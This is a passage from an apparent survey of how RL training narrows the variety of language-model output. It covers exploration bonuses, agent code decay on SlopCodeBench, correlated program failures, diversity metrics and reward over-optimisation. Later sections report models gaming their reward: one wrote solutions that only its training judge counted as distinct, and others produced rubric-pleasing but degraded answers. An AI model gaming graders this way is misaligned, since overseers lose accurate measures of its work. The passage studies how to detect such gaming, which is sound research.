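The models in training gave fewer distinct answers even to the problems they had not solved. Under GRPO, a problem with only wrong answers gives every answer an advantage of zero, so training on that problem should not reduce the variety of its answers. Song and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety on solved problems spreads to unsolved ones. The two sets of unsolved problems may differ in difficulty, which could explain part of the gap in distinct answers but not why training ended with fewer problems solved.

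A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, so most of the variety lost here is in wrong answers. This is not narrowing in the strict sense, which means fewer acceptable solutions. A model could still write all three versions of `all_even` but stop trying unusual ideas on hard problems.

The significance of the overtaking is open to dispute. The untrained models gave fewer than 50 different answers per problem on average, even with many samples. A grader that checks only the final answer would accept a lucky guess or a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning, so success at k = 512 may overstate what a model can work out. Guessing is much harder in programming, where a solution has to pass many tests.

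Results from programming also show that the overtaking is not inevitable. The models that Le Bronnec and colleagues trained on correctness alone were still ahead on average at 100 attempts, although they might be overtaken with more attempts.

Song and colleagues respond with outcome-based exploration, which gives a bonus for final answers that the model has rarely produced. If the model has given answer a to problem x a total of N(x, a) times, the bonus is

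b(x, a) = min(1, 1/√N(x, a)).

An answer that has appeared four times earns a bonus of 0.5, and one that has appeared a hundred times earns 0.1. With this bonus, the models solved more of the training problems but did not reliably do better on new ones. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus made the models return to wrong answers too often. A revised version subtracts a constant from the bonus. If the constant is 0.5, an answer counts against the model once it has appeared more than four times. A third version ignores earlier appearances and penalises answers repeated within the current group.

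The researchers tested the last two versions on four sets of mathematics problems that the models had not trained on, running each experiment three times. Both versions beat ordinary GRPO at nearly every number of attempts. With ordinary GRPO, Llama did worse after 700 training steps than after 100, and both versions reduced this decline. The tests stopped at 32 attempts, so they do not show whether exploration would keep the untrained model from outperforming the trained one at 512.

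Narrowing can directly cause the failure when a model is sampled repeatedly. If the model stops producing the only approach that works, more attempts won't help. The exploration results support this, because rewarding different answers improved performance on new problems. That method would be hard to apply to code, because programs have no short final answer to count.

### Code that has to grow

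A program can pass every test and still be hard to change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures this by having coding agents (language models that can edit files and run commands) extend their own programs. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and the code it wrote earlier, but not the earlier conversation. The specification describes only what the program must do, and the agent never sees the tests.

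In one problem, an agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add support for JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes and support for three more languages. An agent that scattered Python-specific code throughout its first version has a lot to rewrite.

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decay. Erosion is the concentration of complexity in functions that are already complex. Each function has a mass,

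mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one 100-line function of complexity 12 and ten 16-line functions of complexity 3. The large function has a mass of 120 and the small ones 12 each, so erosion is 0.5. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

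None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. The researchers also compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python repositories.

| Measure | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
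| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |

The difference in level between the agents' code and the human repositories is large, but their rates of decay are hard to compare because the steps are different. A step for an agent is a new set of requirements, while a step for a repository is the interval between two commits (saved changes) chosen at random from its history. Human code also became more verbose in about two-thirds of the repositories, so decay is not unique to language models.

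Orlanski and colleagues then added quality instructions. One prompt told the agents to avoid oversized functions, long `if`/`else` chains, trivial wrappers and other common faults. The table compares this prompt with a plain one that asked only for a correct solution.

| Model | Erosion: plain → quality prompt | Verbosity: plain → quality prompt | Checkpoints passed: plain → quality prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
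| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

The agents started with cleaner code, but it generally got worse at about the same rate, except for GPT 5.4's, which improved between the first and last checkpoints. The prompt named several of the faults that the two measures detect, so lower scores are weak evidence that the code was easier to extend. GPT 5.5 passed 18 checkpoints instead of 29. Each figure comes from a single run, and an early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

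Erosion was a poor predictor of results at the next checkpoint. Its correlation was −0.018 with the pass rate and 0.167 with cost, while line count did better on both, at −0.212 and 0.502. This matches the finding on maintainability metrics, where size predicted as much as more elaborate formulas. An optimiser could also lower erosion by keeping every function at a complexity of exactly 10, whether or not it made sense to divide the code that way.

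The benchmark does not measure variety, so it provides no direct evidence that narrowing makes code harder to extend. Any link is probably weak, because how hard a program is to extend depends on the design it has, not on others the model might have written. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a function from 38 lines to 240, with a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options. A wider range of possible designs would not have made this code easier to extend if they were all equally tangled.

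Narrowing could matter at the first checkpoint, when the design is still open. If a model always starts with the same structure and that structure is hard to extend, a developer has no better alternative to choose. The recursive `all_even` was such an alternative for nested lists. A direct test would have an agent write several different first versions, extend them all and compare the best result with the result from its usual design. Until someone runs such a test, poor design explains why code is hard to extend better than narrow output does.

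### Failing together

Safety-critical systems sometimes use N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same job and the system takes a majority vote, so that correct programs can outvote a faulty one. The method works best if the programs fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested for this independence in 1986 with 27 programs and found that programs written separately often failed on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) attributes these shared failures to common readings of ambiguous specifications, common design strategies and similar reasoning.

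A model by Eckhardt and Lee explains the result. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two programs chosen separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The square of the average is the answer under independence. The variance is extra, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs from two different sources, A and B:

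P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance can be negative, so two programs from different sources can fail together less often than independent programs would. The next table applies the formulas to programs that each fail on 1% of inputs.

| Where the failures fall | Both programs fail | Improvement over one program |
|---|---|---|
| Every input is equally hard | 0.01% | 100-fold |
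| 2% of inputs are hard, and half of all programs fail on each | 0.5% | 2-fold |
| Both programs are identical | 1% | none |
| Each source has its own hard inputs | 0% | complete |

If narrowing is complete, the model always writes the same program. θ(x) is then either 0 or 1 for every input, so θ² equals θ and a second copy adds nothing. Narrowing only the naming style or layout does not have this effect, because it does not change which inputs the programs fail on.

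Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, applied these models to programs by 14 language models and to thousands of older human submissions for three contest problems. They paired the programs and counted a pair as failing only when both programs failed. The next table shows how many times more reliable a pair was than a single program. The last column gives the figure expected if the two programs failed independently.

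| Problem and failure rate of one program | Two human programs | Two model programs | One of each | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Pairing a human program with a model's program worked best on both problems. In some comparisons on 3n+1, these mixed pairs were more reliable than they would have been if their two programs failed independently. On the remaining problem, Factors and Factorials, at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, pairs of human programs improved reliability 2,093-fold and pairs of model programs improved it 1,206-fold.

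These ratios are fragile because many of the programs were perfect, which leaves a handful of faulty ones to determine the result at very low failure rates. One combination produced an improvement ratio of more than 2.9 million. The model programs also came from many models, several temperatures and four programming languages, so they were probably more varied than one model's output would be.

The 3n+1 task shows how programs can fail on the same inputs. The task gives two numbers and asks for the longest sequence that starts between them. On 3,725 of the 5,000 test cases, human programs failed about 43% of the time, compared with about 2.5% for programs from commercial models. The tests paired every first number from 1 to 100 with every second number from 1 to 50, and the first number is larger in exactly 3,725 of those pairs. Many people presumably assumed that the smaller number would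 come first. The same number of cases were hard for the smaller, openly available models, so their programs may rely on the same assumption.

On Factors and Factorials, it was the models' programs that failed together. Programs from commercial models failed more than 20% of the time on 98 of the 99 test cases, and Almeida and colleagues suggest that the models missed details of the required output format. A different algorithm would not have prevented such mistakes, because a program can use a new algorithm and still be based on a misreading of the task.

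Nogueira and colleagues tested more problems (224), using 12 models, five programming languages and three kinds of prompt. If failures were independent, two programs that fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests would share F₁F₂/T failures on average, or 0.9 if each fails three of ten. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than this, rising to 72% on edge cases such as the largest permitted input. Some overlap is inevitable because tests differ in difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, but it still limits how much a second program can add.

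Majority voting therefore helped less than independence would predict:

| Programs voting | Share of the possible gain achieved | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 3, from different models | 44% | 0.90 |
| 3, from one model | 27% | 0.92 |
| 5, from different models | 44% | 0.91 |
| 5, from one model | 24% | 0.94 |

Programs from one model were more alike in structure than programs from different models and gained less from voting, as the theory predicts. Yet the groups from one model were more reliable overall, probably because more of them came from strong models and easier problems. Voting among programs from one good model can therefore give better results than voting among a varied group that includes programs from weaker models. The reliability figures are hard to reconcile with the researchers' own count, in which only about two-thirds of the retained programs passed every test, so the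 differences between groups are safer to rely on than the figures themselves.

When narrowing removes programs that would have failed on different inputs, the remaining programs are more likely to fail together. This follows from the formula, and the comparison of one model with several is consistent with it. But neither study compares the same model before and after training for a quality score, so the size of the effect is unknown.

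Whether better prompting would help is also unclear. Nogueira and colleagues asked for unconventional solutions and found almost no change in which tests the programs failed. Jangra and Muresan got more variety by showing one model its earlier solutions than by pooling 24 models, but neither of the reliability studies tried this. The method might lead programs to fail different tests when the failures come from the algorithm, but two programs based on the same misreading of the task would still fail together.

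## Measuring variety, and what each measure misses

Programs can differ in their variable names, control flow or algorithm. Every measure of variety detects some of these differences and misses others, so a model's output can narrow by one measure and show no change by another. Most measures compare outputs in pairs and combine the comparisons into a single number, and the method used for each step affects the result.

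### Comparing programs

The simplest measure counts repeated phrases. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or symbols, and for a whole set of outputs

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams.

Two copies of the line `x = x + 1` contain eight pairs of adjacent symbols, four of them distinct, so distinct-2 is 0.5. Renaming the variable to `total` in the second copy makes seven of the eight pairs distinct and raises the score to 0.875, although both lines still do the same thing. The score also tends to fall as a set grows, because common phrases recur, so only sets of similar size can be compared fairly.

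Other measures give each pair of outputs a distance. An embedding is a vector that a neural network computes for a text or program, and the cosine distance between two embeddings a and b is

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Cosine distance is 0 when two embedding vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. An embedding can place a paraphrase close to the original, but the formula does not show which features the network has learned to emphasise.

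For code, a tool can compare syntax trees, which represent how statements and expressions fit together. If A and B are the sets of fragments in two programs' trees, the Jaccard distance is

1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If one program has 12 fragments, the other has 10, and they share 8, the distance is 1 − 8/14, or 0.43. Renaming a variable doesn't change the distance if the tool first removes the names. But rewriting a `for` loop as a `while` loop raises it even when the algorithm stays the same.

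JPlag, the plagiarism detector, converts each program into a sequence of tokens that leaves out names and layout, then looks for runs of tokens that occur in both. Its similarity is

s(A, B) = 2 × matched tokens / (tokens in A + tokens in B).

JPlag gives programs of 40 and 60 tokens with 30 in common a similarity of 0.6. Inserting useless statements into a copy can break up the matching runs, so JPlag can miss deliberately disguised copies.

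Le Bronnec and colleagues publish two pairs of programs that JPlag and word overlap rank in opposite orders. All four programs find the largest number in a list of mixed items. The programs in the first pair have the same structure but different variable names. In the second pair, one program uses a loop and the other builds a filtered list. The JPlag similarity is 1.00 for the first pair and 0.68 for the second. Word overlap is 0.45 for the first and 0.56 for the second, so by that measure the renamed copies are the more varied pair.

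### Combining the comparisons

The most common summary is the mean pairwise distance. For n outputs,

D = [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j.

With cosine distance between embeddings, this is mean pairwise embedding distance. With d = 1 − s and JPlag's similarity, it is JPlag diversity.

The Vendi score uses the whole table of similarities at once. Let K be an n × n matrix that holds the similarity of every pair of outputs, with 1s on the diagonal, and let λ₁, …, λₙ be the eigenvalues of K/n, which add up to 1. Then

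Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

When a set consists of groups of identical programs and the groups have nothing in common, the non-zero eigenvalues are each group's share of the set. In the earlier example of three identical loops and one completely different recursion, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a score of about 1.75, compared with a mean pairwise distance of 0.5.

Effective rank applies the same exponential formula to the spread of the embeddings:

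effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), with pₖ = sₖ² / Σ sⱼ².

Here sₖ is the k-th singular value of the matrix of embeddings after subtracting the average embedding, so pₖ is the share of the variation along the k-th independent direction. The table gives all three measures for sets of four programs in which any two are either identical or completely different.

| Four programs | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score | Effective rank |
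|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical, one different | 0.50 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.67 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Two identical, two others | 0.83 | 2.83 | 1.96 |
| All different | 1.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 |

Effective rank does not distinguish the first two sets, because two kinds of program differ along only one direction, regardless of how many copies of each there are. It would stay at 1 even if one kind fell from 50% of the output to 1%.

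Mean pairwise distance can miss differences in variety that the Vendi score captures. The distance is 0.5 both for four programs that are all half similar to one another and for three copies and one outlier, but their Vendi scores are 2.93 and 1.75. The distance also barely changes when kinds of program are lost but many remain. If a model writes 100 wholly different kinds equally often and then drops half of them, the mean distance in a large sample falls only from 0.99 to 0.98, while the Vendi score falls from about 100 to 50.

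The Vendi score depends heavily on how similarity is measured. If an embedding gives even unrelated programs a similarity of 0.8, four unrelated programs score only 1.8, so Vendi scores from different embeddings are not comparable. The *DivAlgo* results showed that scores from sets of different sizes are not comparable either.

These differences can reverse a finding. Le Bronnec and colleagues measured the same trained models with both JPlag diversity and a Vendi score computed from code embeddings. After training with PKPO, the variant of the pass@k reward, average JPlag diversity was higher but the average Vendi score was 0.13 lower. The Vendi score rose in 57.6% of the comparisons, so larger falls in a minority of them must have pulled the average down.

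### Syntax and approach on Kaggle

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) is the most extensive comparison of surface and approach diversity in published code. It covers 61,565 public Python submissions to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, from 2019 to mid-2026. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem, so a change in similarity is less likely to reflect a change in topic.

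Burtch removed comments and explicit copies, then represented each program in two ways. One was TF-IDF, a list of the symbols and pairs of symbols in a program, with more weight on those that are rare in other programs. The other was an embedding from Voyage, a model trained for code search. To check what each one measures, Burtch wrote 25 test programs by combining five machine-learning methods with five naming conventions:

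| Pair of test programs | TF-IDF distance | Voyage distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, different names | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Different methods, same names | 0.10 | 0.27 |

On these programs, TF-IDF responds mostly to names and Voyage mostly to methods. Real submissions differ in many more ways, so the two measures probably don't separate names from methods as cleanly there.

Burtch then compared trends before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The average TF-IDF distance between submissions to a contest was about 0.78 at that point, and its trend turned downwards by 0.0017 a month, or roughly 0.07 in total by mid-2026. Relative to its earlier trend, effective rank in TF-IDF also fell by about 7, from a starting point of 33. Neither measure changed significantly in the Voyage embeddings.

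The change in Voyage distance was not significant, but the distance may still have fallen. The estimate was a fall of 0.0007 a month, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.0021 to a rise of 0.0006, which includes a fall as fast as the one in TF-IDF. Effective rank gives better evidence that approaches stayed varied, because its interval in the Voyage embeddings excludes anything close to the fall in syntax. A second embedding model, from Cohere, also showed no decline on either measure.

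One of Burtch's own analyses finds some convergence in approach. A classifier estimated which submissions contained comments written by a language model. Where the share of such submissions was ten percentage points higher, the average TF-IDF distance was 0.017 lower and the average Voyage distance was 0.009 lower. Both differences were statistically significant, but the link between this share and effective rank in the Voyage embeddings was not. Syntax seems to have converged much more than approach, but these results don't support the conclusion that approach was unaffected.

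The parts of the code that converged are consistent with this explanation. Variable names, imported libraries and routine calls for loading and plotting data became more alike, while calls to machine-learning algorithms did not. The clearest case is the random seed, a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Almost any value works, but programmers have long favoured 42, after a joke in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among submissions that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT appeared to 91.9% in May 2026. Burtch suggests that contestants tell an AI assistant which algorithm to use and leave the rest to its defaults. The study's data did not include the prompts, so this is a plausible guess.

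Convergence may also carry a risk that can't be seen in any single program. Kaggle ranks entries on a public test set during a contest and on a private one at the end. Burtch found that, across 129 competitions, those with more similar code had larger drops from the public score to the private one. Severe drops were about twice as common in the contests with the most similar code. Burtch measured the drops only for teams that had published no code, so the similarity and the drops were measured on different programs. But most of the variation in similarity comes from differences between contests, so the task itself could explain both the similar code and the drops.

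Kaggle rewards contestants who find something their rivals have missed, which may have kept their approaches varied. Burtch expects more convergence in routine programming, where developers have less reason to be original. The study also does not isolate any effect of training assistants on quality scores, since a habit such as using 42 could come entirely from the code in the assistants' training data.

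Embeddings may be an unreliable measure of approach because they also respond to wording. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, reworded solutions to mathematics problems without changing the method, for instance by writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0. After rewording, solutions with the same method were further apart than original solutions with different methods, both in embeddings and in a count of shared word pairs. Solutions to the same problem also share much of their text, such as the restated question, whatever method they use, and this hides the part that differs. These results may not apply to code, and Burtch's test programs show that Voyage can separate methods in simple cases. Still, an embedding that mixes wording with method could miss a moderate loss of approaches.

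### Naming styles on GitHub

Naming is easier to measure than approach. *code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined about a million files from 22,074 GitHub repositories linked to research papers. In Python, the share of function names in snake case (lower-case words joined by underscores, as in `all_even`) rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Variable names in snake case also became more common, and function names grew longer. Language models favour snake case and longer function names when they write or revise code.

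The timing suggests that models contributed, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the trends began before language models came into wide use. They did not determine which repositories contained model-written code. Fewer naming habits changed clearly in C and C++.

A shift towards the style that models prefer also does not necessarily reduce variety. If names are classified only as snake case or not, a rise in snake case from 41% to 50% makes the mix more even, and the Vendi score rises slightly, from 1.97 to 2.00. If the other names are spread evenly over four styles, the same shift lowers the score from about 4.5 to 4.0. We therefore can't tell from the percentage of snake case alone whether variety rose or fell.

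The result also depends on whether code is compared within one programming language or across several. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) compares repositories created in September 2025 that have commits showing signs of a language model with those that don't. The repositories with such commits used longer names and more often used the function-naming style already common in their language. Code within each language may therefore be growing more uniform while the languages keep their separate conventions. However, because the study compares different repositories at one time, the difference may exist only because teams that already followed conventions closely were more likely to use a model.

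### Style and content in prose

Writing shows a similar split between form and content. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release, summarises a paper by Sourati and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* that analysed more than 880,000 texts, including news articles, essays and Reddit stories. The researchers also had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite thousands of human-written texts. Rewriting reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%, but in 87% of cases the similarity in meaning between the original and the rewrite was above 0.95.

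The similarity score compares each text with its own rewrite, so it shows that the models mostly kept the writer's meaning. It does not directly measure variety across the texts, although if each text keeps its meaning, the group should stay about as varied in content as before. The result also comes only from rewriting, where a person has already supplied the ideas. When people ask a model for a metaphor or a story from scratch, the model supplies the content too, and that content can repeat, as with the rivers and lighthouses described earlier.

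Uniform style can matter even when rewriting preserves the content. Computer models were on average six percentage points less accurate at inferring authors' personal characteristics from the rewritten texts than from the originals. Psychologists who study people through their writing lose information as a result, though writers who value privacy may welcome the change.

### Counting acceptable outputs only

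Karouzos and colleagues showed that variety can fall partly because a model gives fewer wrong answers. In an extreme hypothetical case, a model writes 16 programs, of which two are working loops, two are working recursions and twelve fail in unrelated ways. If the similarity between two programs is 1 when they are of the same kind and 0 otherwise, the Vendi score is 13.5. After training, the model writes eight working loops and eight working recursions, and the score falls to 2. The score for the working programs alone is 2 before and after training.

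Lee and colleagues leave out wrong answers in their measure, coverage, which is the average number of different approaches among N correct solutions:

cov@N = E[number of approaches in N correct solutions].

If 90% of a model's correct programs use loops and 10% use recursion, cov@16 is 2 − 0.9¹⁶ − 0.1¹⁶, or about 1.81. It is 2.00 for a 50:50 split, 1.97 for 80:20 and 1.15 for 99:1. The measure therefore changes little under moderate concentration, but it is easy to interpret as the number of different approaches someone can expect among 16 correct solutions.

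To compare models fairly, Lee and colleagues kept only problems on which every version of their smaller model produced at least 16 correct solutions. The results therefore cover only problems that the untrained model could already solve, and variety may change differently on harder ones.

The filter is also limited by its criterion for what is acceptable. The awkward `while` version of `all_even` passes every test, so it would be included as useful variety in a count of working programs. A developer who cares about readability would need to exclude it with a grader that the model was not trained on. Stories and advice can't be checked by running tests, so the result depends on what a person or judge accepts.

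### What counts as different

No single definition of a difference suits every task. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, define eight kinds of task and say what kind of variety a user would want in each. Five of them show the range:

| Task | Example | Useful differences |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | the largest Spanish-speaking country | none |
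| Several correct answers | any Spanish-speaking country | other correct answers |
| Problem with one solution | how many divisors 196 has | methods of solving it |
| Creative writing | a riddle | creative elements, such as theme or tone |
| Advice | a Mother's Day gift | points of view |

A general request for variety can produce wrong answers when a question has only one correct answer, as in the first row. When Jain and colleagues asked models for different answers to such questions, the models gave two on average, at least one of which had to be wrong.

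To test their categories, the researchers had 22 people label 105 pairs of answers as the same or different. Half got a general definition and half got the definition for the task. The two groups largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation with the general group's labels was 0.63 for shared vocabulary and 0.78 for embedding distance. Language-model judges given the task definition reached 0.90 to 0.94.

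There were only 15 pairs for each kind of task, and the study left out problems with one solution because the annotators did not know enough mathematics. Those problems are the closest to programming, so the high correlations do not show that a judge can recognise different algorithms. Lee and colleagues tested this for mathematics. Annotators labelled 80 pairs of correct solutions, and two people agreed on 64 of them. A GPT-5.2 judge matched 62 of those 64 labels. Its overall agreement of 85% implies that it matched only six of the other 16, where people disagreed and the researchers chose the label. The judge is therefore reliable when the difference is clear and much less reliable in borderline cases.

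The kind of variety that is useful in code depends on what a developer wants it for. A developer choosing a first design needs programs with different structures, while one running a majority vote needs programs that fail on different inputs, which neither JPlag nor an embedding measures. These different needs are a reason to measure variety at more than one level. *MARTI-MARS²* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this by assessing the meaning, algorithms and reasoning of generated programs separately.

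The definition of variety also affects whether more varied answers seem worse. When Jain and colleagues measured GPT-4o's variety by vocabulary and its quality with a reward model, more varied answers scored much lower. When they used the task definitions for variety and a judge with a checklist for quality, the gap nearly disappeared. The reward model may have caused some of the original gap by underrating unusual answers. But the checklist scores run only from 1 to 5, which could be too coarse to show a small drop in quality.

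### When the measure becomes the reward

A measure of variety is a proxy, so a model can learn to raise it without becoming more varied in the way that matters. Lee and colleagues examined DIVER, which adds a reward for differences in wording or equations when training a model on mathematics. DIVER kept wording varied, but 80.6% of the gain in textual variety during training came from solutions that used the same approach. The cov@16 of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 2.30 before training to 1.52 with the wording reward, and to 1.79 with ordinary GRPO.

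One response is to reward variety in approach directly. Lee and colleagues had a judge, Qwen3.5-35B, sort each set of correct solutions into groups by approach. In the main version, each solution in a group of n earned a bonus of 1/√n. Eight solutions with the same approach earn 0.35 each, or 2.8 in total, while eight split evenly between two approaches earn 0.5 each, or 4 in total. A second version softened the bonus for small groups, and a third used 1/n.

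The researchers then measured cov@16 with the judge that had supplied the reward and with GPT-5.2, which had played no part in this training:

| Model | Training judge | Held-out judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Bonus of 1/√n | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| Softened bonus | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| Bonus of 1/n | 1.71 | 1.49 |

The held-out judge counted fewer approaches after training with any of the three bonuses than after ordinary training. The training judge, whose counts the bonuses rewarded, counted more approaches than under ordinary training for two of the three, though one of those differences was less than 0.01. No bonus raised either judge's count above its level before training.

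The strongest sign of gaming is that GPT-5.2 found more approaches than the training judge in the two models that had never received the bonus, but fewer in all three that had. A consistently stricter or more lenient judge would not explain this reversal. With the 1/√n bonus, coverage fell over training by 18% according to the training judge and by 38% according to GPT-5.2. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write solutions that only the training judge would count as different.

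The model solved slightly more problems on a single attempt with any of the bonuses than after ordinary GRPO. Anyone who tracked only accuracy and the training judge's count would have had little reason for concern. The experiment tested one small model on mathematics alone, so a stronger judge or a larger model might give a better result. A cruder reward for using different equations left the model with more approaches, 1.88 by the held-out judge's count, than any of the three rewards designed to preserve them.

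## Held-out tasks, independent graders and monitoring

Lee and colleagues detected that their model was gaming the training judge by having a second judge, not used in training, also count the approaches. The same test works for any score. At regular checkpoints, a team records the optimised score and the grade from a held-out grader, meaning a test, tool, judge or person whose grades the optimiser never uses. If both improve, the output is probably getting better, but if the score keeps rising while the held-out grade falls, the system is probably gaming the score.

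The held-out grader can be biased and still be useful. A constant error doesn't affect whether its scores rise or fall, so the direction of the two curves matters more than the distance between them. But the test can mislead if the grader's errors change as the output changes, for instance if it gives lower scores to a format that the model uses more and more.

### Patches that overfit their tests

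Researchers in automated program repair ran into this problem before language models wrote much code. A repair tool takes a faulty program and a set of tests and tries edits until every test passes. One tool, GenProg, deletes statements or copies them from elsewhere in the program, favours the variants that pass more tests, and recombines them. In many early evaluations, researchers judged the repaired program by the same tests, which it was bound to pass.

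Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, used two independent test suites for each program. They collected 998 faulty student homework submissions for six small C programs, such as one that finds the median of three numbers. The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment's description, and a tool generated most of the other from a correct solution. Two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, repaired the programs using one suite, and the researchers checked the results with the other.

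The patches often broke behaviour that the first suite did not cover. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. Suites that covered more of the program led to better patches, and the instructor's tests led to better patches than the generated ones. Combining several patches for the same bug helped only slightly. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs, and the tools did no worse.

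These programs were about 13 to 24 lines long and each suite had only 6 to 10 tests, so the size of the effect may differ in large software. Le, Thung and colleagues later found overfitting also in tools that construct patches by analysing what the program means rather than by trial and error.

### The over-optimisation curve

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton applied the test to reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They found that the gold reward, which stands in for true quality, rises, peaks and then falls as optimisation proceeds. Bajaj describes the turning point as a KL budget, beyond which the model has moved so far from its starting distribution that higher scores go with worse output. A single measurement at the end of training can therefore mislead, because a model may finish above its starting level but well below its best.

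Yang, Guo and colleagues found the same curve with rubrics in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). They used GRPO to train Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, each graded the model's answers to questions from separate benchmarks. Claude cost at least 20 times as much per token, so they could afford it for occasional checks but not for grading every training answer.

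On the medical questions, both judges' scores for the 8B model rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between them widened from 29 points to 44. On the science questions, Claude's score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600.

These falls could have come from a judge whose errors depend on style, but not from one that was only stricter. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the maximum length. Readers would probably dislike such answers too. But some of the fall on science questions may have happened because the length limit cut answers off, and a team could fix that problem without changing the rubric.

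Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning signal that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, draw ten answers per prompt, and compute how probable the same model finds those answers with and without the rubric. The signal is

Δ = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it),

measured per token. It is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model comes to write, without seeing the rubric, the kind of answer it would write if it did. In four training runs, Δ followed the marks of their three-judge panel closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. The training judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint every time, so it never gave a reason to stop.

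But the panel used the same rubrics. In the medical run with the stronger judge, Δ kept improving until the end, even though judges without a rubric preferred the original model's answers. Δ can therefore help detect errors in applying a rubric, but not omissions from the rubric.

### Leaving criteria out of the reward

Yang and colleagues also tried to make the rubric harder to game. Their method, Rubric Dropout, randomly removes a share f of the criteria from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. Within a step, all 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria. Otherwise, one answer could beat another merely because its hardest criterion was missing.

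Suppose two answers each lead their group's average by 4 points. One gains its whole lead from a single criterion, perhaps with a stock phrase, while the other gains 1 point on each of four criteria. If every criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads average 2 points. The variance of a lead is

f(1 − f) × Σ (lead on each criterion)²,

which gives a standard deviation of 2 points for the first answer and 1 point for the second. Training therefore gets a less consistent signal from the single trick. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as a proven explanation. The trick still earns as much on average as the broader improvement.

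The table shows Claude's scores for the 8B model, in per cent.

| Criteria left out | Medicine: peak | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Even with half the criteria left out, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600. An ordinary run that stopped near step 200 would have scored about 10 points more than the dropout run averaged later, so in this experiment stopping at the right time would have helped more than changing the reward. No one could have used the reward on the training questions to decide when to stop, because it averaged between 94% and 98% in all six of these runs.

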